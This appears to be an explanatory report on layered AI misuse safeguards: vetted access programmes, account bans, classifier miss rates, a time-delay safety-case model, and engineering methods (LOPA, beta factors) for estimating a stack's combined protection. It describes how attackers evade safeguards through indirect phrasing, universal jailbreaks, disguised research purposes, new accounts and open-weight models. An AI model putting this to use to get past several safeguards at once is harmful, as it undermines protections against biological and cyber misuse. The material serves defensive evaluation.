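OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to show a research purpose that fits their mission and to agree to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI offers a separate life sciences model only to vetted organisations, and eligible ones worldwide have been able to apply since September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Researchers can apply for advanced capabilities through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

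For approved users, the identity check partly replaces other layers. In 2025 Anthropic let some manually vetted users work with models without classifiers restricting the output. The current cyber programmes keep more safeguards in place. Anthropic still bans extortion and denial-of-service attacks in every tier, and OpenAI warns that some safeguards can block requests even with Daybreak Red.

This makes good vetting very important. Suppose the ordinary stack misses 0.2% of harmful requests and the relaxed one misses 50%. If approved users make only 4 of every 1,000 harmful attempts, they get 2 harmful answers on average, about as many as the other 996 attempts produce.

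Vetted access can still be worthwhile, because it lets a developer keep the public safeguards strict without shutting out every specialist. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. It continued to divert requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and planned to serve professional biologists through vetted access instead.

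### Who gets past an identity check?

In Karne's tests, indirect phrasing got past both refusal training and guard classifiers. Identity checks don't depend on how a request is worded, so such phrasing does not help someone pass one. They should therefore fail more independently of these two safeguards than the two do of each other. OpenAI does not expect its identity checks to prevent all misuse, but says they reduce the risk in combination with its cyber safeguards.

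Access limits and content safeguards can still share a weakness, because people with money, skill or a real laboratory may be better at getting past both. Suppose 1,000 people want harmful help and 100 of them are skilled. An identity check keeps out 95% of the unskilled and half of the skilled, so 95 people get in. The content safeguards eventually fail against 1% of unskilled people and 20% of skilled ones. Without the identity check, 29 of the 1,000 would succeed. The check admits 9.5% of people, so multiplying 29 by 9.5% predicts that about 3 would succeed with it in place. In this example, about 10 would succeed, nearly all of them skilled.

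CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that they had got round geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic did not know whether they were trying to make a deadly pathogen.

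Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases, all involving scientists. Five detected cases are weak evidence of how common such use is, but they suggest a limit to vetting, since a programme that looks for real scientists with real institutions could approve somebody like this. But Anthropic's monitoring did work as a second layer, eventually catching people whom the geographic restrictions had failed to keep out.

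### A ban needs a trigger

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn, throttle, suspend or cut off users it suspects of a violation. If its only grounds for suspicion are flags from the classifier that screens requests, the company cannot ban a user for a request the classifier misses.

A simple ban rule shows how strong this dependence is. If the system bans an account at the third request the classifier flags, and the classifier misses each harmful request independently with probability m, an average of 3m/(1 − m) harmful requests get past the classifier before the ban.

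| Classifier's miss rate | Missed out of 1,000 requests, no bans | Missed before a ban at the third flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 500 | 3 |
| 99%, with a good jailbreak | 990 | 297 |

The ban reduces the number of missed requests 300-fold for a person whose requests the classifier usually catches, but only about threefold for a person with a good jailbreak. A developer who measured the benefit of bans on ordinary misuse and multiplied it by the classifier's protection would badly overestimate the combined protection against skilled attackers.

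Bans add more protection when they are based on a different source of evidence. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards included more powerful classifiers that looked for jailbreaks offline, after the exchange. If such a check spots half of the requests that the first classifier missed, and one detection is enough for a ban, the person with the jailbreak gets about two requests past the first classifier instead of 297. However, the person keeps those answers and can start again if opening a new account is easy, so a ban also relies on the identity check to make that harder.

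### Safeguards as added time

Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards as a source of delay for a novice who spends weeks on a harmful project, rather than multiplying miss rates. They do this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low.

Their model needs two estimates from experts. The first is the time-cost curve, p(t), the chance that a project succeeds if the novice spends time t on it. The second is the willingness-to-pay distribution, which describes how much time novices will spend before they give up. If f(t) is the density of that distribution, a is the expected number of attempts in a year and D is the damage from a success, the annual risk is

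risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The experts estimate one time-cost curve without the AI model, p_none, and another with an unprotected version of it, p_pre. The curve with safeguards, p_post, comes from red-teamers, who record how long they need to get harmful requests answered. Let E(r) be the extra time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests. A novice who makes Q requests a day to an unprotected model reaches request r after r/Q days. With safeguards the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, so

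p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

For example, a novice who makes two requests a day will have made 40 after 20 days, and might then have a 10% chance of success. If getting past the safeguards for those requests adds 30 days, the chance reaches 10% on day 50 instead, when fewer novices will still be trying.

Clymer and colleagues define uplift as the risk that the protected AI model adds, which is the risk with the model minus the risk without it.

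A rate limit may do little in this model. In the paper's example, experts judge that novices gain nothing from more than three answered requests a day, so only a very low cap would slow the project itself. A higher cap could still slow the search for a jailbreak.

### When do delays multiply?

The delays from separate layers add up, but their effects on the number of people who continue can multiply. Suppose each of two layers delays a project by 15 days.

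If people give up at a steady rate, after 20 days on average, the share still willing to continue after t days is e^(−t/20). A 15-day delay therefore leaves e^(−15/20), or 47%, of those still trying, however long they have already spent. A second 15-day delay leaves 47% of that 47%, or 22% of the original group. Multiplying the two shares is exact because e^(−30/20) = e^(−15/20) × e^(−15/20).

Patience probably varies, though. With a heavier tail, where the share still willing after t days is 1/(1 + t/20), one delay leaves 57% and two leave 40%, whereas multiplying predicts 33%. The second delay removes a smaller share of the remaining people because the least patient have already left.

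| Number of 15-day delays | Still willing, steady rate of giving up | Still willing, heavier tail | Heavier tail, predicted by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 22% | 40% | 33% |
| 4 | 5% | 25% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 12% | 0.4% |

This heavier tail appears if each person gives up at a constant rate and those rates are exponentially distributed across people. It has the same form as the chance of escaping infection when emissions are unequal, which is 1/(1 + D) at k = 1, but with the dose D replaced by the delay divided by 20 days. Persistent people make a series of delays less effective, much as hard requests do to a series of filters.

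Multiplying can also underestimate the protection. If everybody is willing to lose exactly 25 days, a first delay may stop nobody, but adding a second stops everybody because the total exceeds 25 days.

Even if people give up at a steady rate, multiplying overstates the layers' combined protection when both delay the same projects most. This can happen because some projects need more harmful answers than others. If each layer delays half of the projects by 5 days and the other half by 25, 53% of people remain after one layer and 34% after two, compared with the 28% that multiplying predicts. If the second layer instead delayed the first half by 25 days and the second half by 5, every project would lose 30 days and only 22% of people would remain. As with miss rates, layers protect better together when they are strong in different places.

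All of this assumes that each layer adds its own delay, which is not true if one universal jailbreak gets past both. Delays can also overlap, as when someone searches for a jailbreak on one account while waiting for approval of another.

### Testing bans separately

Clymer and colleagues recommend testing bans separately from the other safeguards, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks and produce more erratic results. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A second red team estimates how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks that a banned person must pass to open a new account. Experts adjust that estimate for illegal methods that the red team cannot use.

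The method accounts well for the dependence of bans on the classifiers. A person with a good jailbreak triggers few flags in the main test and receives few time penalties, so the developer does not credit bans with stopping requests that the classifiers missed. The time per ban is less certain, because a second replacement account might be harder to get than the first if the developer recognises the person, or easier if the person has found a seller.

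### After a universal jailbreak

The model also estimates how quickly a developer must respond when safeguards collapse. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which novices started projects at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly made the protected model as helpful as the unprotected one. Risk began to rise quickly but took three months to pass the acceptable threshold, because a project takes time even with the jailbreak. A developer who repaired the safeguards or restricted access within one month would therefore have acted in time.

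The three-month figure follows from the example's parameters and is not a measurement of how long developers have. In the simulation, the jailbreak does not change how many people try or when they start, but news of a working jailbreak could attract new people and bring back some who had given up. Clymer and colleagues note that one month is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days.

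Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false, although they think a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. The model assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, which is cautious because it leaves out the benefit of an identity check that deters people before they begin. It also assumes that attempts are independent, which is harder to defend when people share jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues also warn against excessive caution, since evaluations that keep "crying wolf" would burden companies unnecessarily.

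### Open-weight models bypass the whole stack

Anybody can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own hardware. There is no account to ban, and the only filters are those the user chooses to install. The model may still have refusal training, but users can remove the refusals with further training. If somebody can get the same help from such a model, every layer around a company's model fails at once, including the identity check.

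In Clymer and colleagues' terms, a comparable open-weight model raises the risk that exists without the company's model. If novices would succeed once a year without the company's model and ten times with an unprotected version, perfect safeguards would prevent nine successes a year. But if an open-weight model already let them succeed seven times a year, the same safeguards would prevent only three.

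The time equation does not include this limit. If E(r) is very large, p_post falls below p_none, as though people had to keep using the protected model even when another route was quicker. A developer should therefore never let the estimated chance of success with safeguards fall below the chance without its model.

How much this matters depends on the task. Anthropic said weaker models could match what Amazon's bypass got out of Fable 5. In biology, however, Anthropic judged in August 2026 that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". Safeguards can restrict access to such a capability until somebody releases an open-weight model that matches it.

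Some measures still work after that. Clymer and colleagues mention using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, which lowers an attacker's chance of success whichever model they use.

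## What may a safety claim assume about a stack?

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide how much protection to assume its safeguards provide together. Engineers who design chemical plants and oil platforms face a similar decision, because they rely on several imperfect layers of protection against rare disasters. They multiply failure probabilities only for layers that meet certain conditions, and they often add an allowance for causes that disable several layers at once.

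### Layers of protection analysis

Layers of protection analysis, or LOPA, estimates how often a particular accident will happen at a plant. The analyst starts with the frequency of an initiating event, the first thing to go wrong, and multiplies it by the probability that each protection layer fails when needed. Suppose the level gauge on a fuel tank fails once every ten years in a way that would make the tank overflow. If an alarm and an automatic shut-off valve each fail one time in ten, the tank will overflow once in 1,000 years on average.

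British regulators and companies wrote *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot. Under this guidance, a layer counts only if it can prevent the accident on its own, is independent of the initiating event and of all other layers, and can be audited.

To prevent an accident, a layer has to detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. A sensor with an alarm only detects, so the analyst counts it as part of another layer unless someone is there to respond and has a way to stop the flow. By the same rule, the two stages of an escalation cascade would count as one layer, because a flag from the first stage blocks nothing unless the second stage confirms it.

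In the simplest version of LOPA, independence means that layers have no parts in common. If the alarm in the example takes its reading from the gauge that failed, the analyst gives it no credit, and the estimate rises to one overflow in 100 years. Two layers that depend on the same valve or operator count as one. In a more detailed analysis, the analyst can accept "sufficient" independence but has to examine how each component might fail.

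Audits matter because a layer can get worse over time. Under the guidance, operators should ask what could degrade a layer, what to check and how often. AI safeguards can get worse too, as refusal training did in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested. AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, also lists "management of change" among the core attributes of a protection layer.

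The guidance limits how much some layers can lower the estimated risk. The limit is tenfold for an alarm that runs through the plant's ordinary control system and for automatic protection that doesn't comply with the relevant safety standard. Automatic protection that does comply can lower the estimate by more.

### Independence on paper

Analysts don't always follow these rules. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009), written for the UK's safety regulator, examined 15 studies of fuel tanks. Many failed to show that the layers were independent, and often the same level sensor or controller seemed to be part of more than one layer. One study listed the tank gauge as a possible cause of an overflow and then counted an alarm that relied on that gauge as protection.

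Most of the studies also assumed that the gauge equipment fails one time in ten and that operators fail to respond to one alarm in ten. They took the figure from a published standard and gave no evidence that it was right for the site. Only one study checked how much its result depended on an assumption.

Chambers and colleagues worked from the documents alone and acknowledge that some of their comments may be wrong. The mistakes in the studies may also have done limited harm, since most of the studies recommended a better overfill protection system anyway. But the studies' analysts worked in a field that explicitly requires independence, and many of them assumed independence without showing it.

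Searching AI safeguards for shared parts would miss much of the problem. Gemma and Qwen3Guard have no components in common, but indirect wording got requests past both in Karne's tests. A LOPA analyst who looked only at the system diagram would have counted them as two independent layers.

### The beta factor

When engineers can't rule out common causes, they estimate the share of failures those causes produce. K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model to do this in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backups.

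Suppose each of two layers fails with probability m. Failures with a common cause have probability βm, and they always affect both layers. The remaining failures have probability (1 − β)m in each layer and are independent, so they coincide with probability (1 − β)²m². Adding the two gives

joint failure probability ≈ (1 − β)²m² + βm

If each layer fails 1% of the time and β is 10%, the first term is 0.0081% and the second is 0.1%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% given by the product rule.

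| Each layer fails | Both fail, by the product rule | Both fail, with β = 10% | Share of joint failures with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.8% | 55% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 99% |

Making both layers ten times more reliable cuts the first term a hundredfold but the second only tenfold, so once the layers are reliable, common causes account for nearly all joint failures. A third layer hardly helps, because in the model a common cause disables every layer. At a β of 10%, a stack fails at least a tenth as often as one of its layers, however many layers it has. Adding safeguards likewise can't reduce failures below a fixed level if some harmful requests always get past every safeguard.

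The value of β is hard to know. The international standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of 37 questions on matters such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. The answers give a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary.

Field data suggest higher values of β. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. For seven groups of equipment, they recommend a β of 11% to 20%, compared with 5% to 7% in an industry handbook. Since joint failures are nearly proportional to β when layers are reliable, earlier calculations may have underestimated them by a factor of two or more. Some installations had no common-cause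 failures in certain equipment groups, while others had far more than expected.

Gemma and Qwen3Guard each missed about 11% of Karne's directly worded requests, and 3.4% got past both. The formula gives a β of about 25% for these figures. This is higher than any value recommended for oil and gas equipment, but it comes from one pair of safeguards and one kind of wording.

### When an attacker chooses the cause

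For a valve, β is an average over the causes that occur in ordinary operation, such as corrosion or poor maintenance. A cause such as cold weather doesn't become more common because it jams several valves at once. But someone who finds a disguise that fools several safeguards has good reason to keep using it.

Suppose people send 100,000 harmful requests to a stack of two layers that each miss 1%, with a β of 10%. About 100 requests get past both layers for a common reason, and about eight more do so by coincidence. If attackers work out what the 100 have in common and send only requests of that kind, the joint miss rate rises from 0.11% to 100%, although neither layer has changed.

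Alotaibi and Ahmed write that in security, the common cause is an adversary. An engineer can use last year's β because next year's causes will probably be similar, but a developer would need a separate β for each kind of attacker and would have to remeasure it whenever attackers changed their methods.

Rausand and Lundteigen's distinction between root causes and coupling factors carries over better from engineering. The root cause sets off a joint failure, and the coupling factor makes several components vulnerable to that cause. The attacker supplies the root cause, but the developer can still reduce the coupling. For example, if a guard classifier relies on explicit wording as heavily as the model does, the developer can retrain it to rely on wording less.

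Differences in design are only a rough guide to whether safeguards fail on the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that researchers studying combined safeguards generally assume that methods that look different fail on different inputs, without measuring whether they do.

### What AI bodies ask for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all this is sufficient. The evidence can include attacks on "either all safeguards combined or individual components". The institute therefore accepts tests of the combined safeguards but doesn't require them, and none of the five steps calls for evidence that layers fail independently.

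This flexibility has a practical reason. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduces Clymer and colleagues' safety case, notes that evaluating all safeguards at once is often difficult.

The second update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) states that combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring strengthens protection against misuse. The 2026 edition illustrates this with a Swiss cheese diagram, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. That edition is meant to inform policymakers and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*. It therefore does not require proof that the safeguards are independent or a test of the whole stack.

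The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires more of developers, although it is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), developers of models with systemic risk must set acceptable risk levels before deployment, use appropriate and proportionate mitigations, and keep monitoring the model. To compare a model's risk with an acceptable level, a developer needs an estimate of the safeguards' combined effect. These general duties leave open whether the developer can get that estimate by multiplying separate test results.

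Twelve companies have published safety frameworks describing how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and notes that new laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies accountable.

Developers' technical publications provide different kinds of evidence about their stacks. Anthropic's report attacks on a complete classifier system and give some evidence about how independent its parts are. OpenAI's jailbreak results for GPT-6 Astra cover only the model without the rest of its stack.

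The clearest request for independence is in *Response to NIST RFI* (2024), in which the think tank IAPS advised the US standards institute to recommend "multiple measures with independent failure mechanisms". This is sensible advice for designing a stack, but a developer would still have to measure whether mechanisms that look independent fail separately.

### Four ways to estimate a stack's protection

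A developer could estimate a stack's miss rate by multiplying the layers' standalone miss rates, crediting only the best layer, measuring each layer on the requests that earlier ones missed, or attacking the complete stack. The first three methods give very different estimates in a hypothetical test of 2,000 harmful requests against three layers, any of which can block a request.

| Layer | Missed when tested alone | Missed among requests that got past earlier layers |
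|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 200 of 2,000 (10%) |
| Refusal training | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Output classifier | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |

| Method | Estimated joint miss rate | Harmful answers expected from 10,000 such requests |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the standalone miss rates | 0.1% | 10 |
| Measure each layer on what earlier layers missed | 1% | 100 |
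| Credit only the best layer | 5% | 500 |

**Multiplying standalone rates** is the most convenient method, because different teams can test different layers, and a developer who replaces one layer only has to test the new one. In this case it underestimates the joint miss rate tenfold. It overestimates that rate only when the layers tend to miss different requests.

LOPA's tenfold limit would not help much, because it prevents exaggerated claims for one layer but doesn't correct for overlap between layers. Applying it to every layer would reduce the credit for the output classifier from twentyfold to tenfold and raise the estimate from 0.1% to 0.2%, still a fifth of the measured rate.

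Allowing for common causes can give a better estimate if β is right. For components with different failure rates, Rausand and Lundteigen use the geometric mean, which here is 10%. A β of 10% then gives a joint miss rate of 1.1%, close to the measured rate, while a β of 5% gives 0.6% and a β of 20% gives 2.1%. The estimate depends almost entirely on β, and a developer with enough data to estimate β for this stack could count the joint misses directly.

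**Crediting only the best layer.** If no layer changes what the others receive, an any-block stack can't miss more of a fixed set of requests than its best layer does. The developer needs only one good test and doesn't have to assume anything about correlation. In the example, the resulting estimate is five times too high, which could lead the developer to delay a useful model or tighten the safeguards until they refuse many more harmless requests. The developer also gets no credit for adding a second layer, even one that catches most of what the best layer misses.

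It can still be too optimistic, because the best layer against one attack may be poor against another, as the guard classifier was in the experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed. A safer version takes the best layer's miss rate under each attack and uses the highest. In their experiment this would be 7%, the refusal instruction's miss rate against attack family B.

**Measuring what earlier layers missed** gives the true joint miss rate for the tested requests, and may take almost no extra work. A developer who has tested all three layers on the same 2,000 requests already has the data, but has to keep each layer's result for every request. Nobody can tell from the total misses per layer (200, 400 and 100) that 20 requests got past all three. If one layer changes the next layer's input, the developer has to run the layers in sequence instead.

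Measuring the joint miss rate takes more requests when the stack is very good, because few get through. With 20 successes in 2,000 requests, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.6% to 1.5%. If no request gets through, the developer can't claim a rate of zero. At a true joint miss rate of m, the chance that all n requests fail is about e^(−mn), which is 5% when mn is 3, so the upper 95% limit is about 3/n. A developer would need about 30,000 separate harmful requests with no successes to support a claim that the rate is at most 0.01%. Rewordings of the same few hundred questions would not be a good substitute.

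The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the requests in the test. The estimate is too high for ordinary misuse if the test consists mainly of jailbreaks that worked before, and too low if attackers find a disguise that the test doesn't include.

**Attacking the complete stack.** The invented case has no figure for this method, because the result depends on who attacks and for how long. It is usually the most expensive option, because it takes many hours of skilled work. But it is the only one of the four that covers both interactions between layers and people who adapt to the layers. The result can be too cautious if the red team is far more skilled than real misusers, and too optimistic if real misusers have more time or better ideas.

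Clymer and colleagues suggest several ways to make the result more credible. The red-teamers should be more competent on average than the novices they represent, have at least the same resources and earn large sums for succeeding. The developer should not train the safeguards on the red team's requests, except through normal patching, because the stack might become good at stopping those particular testers. The red team should also keep attacking after release, when many more people are looking for weaknesses, and should be allowed to use jailbreaks that others have published or put up for sale.

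Even then, a developer has reason to keep testing each layer separately, because the full stack can keep blocking attacks after one layer has stopped working.
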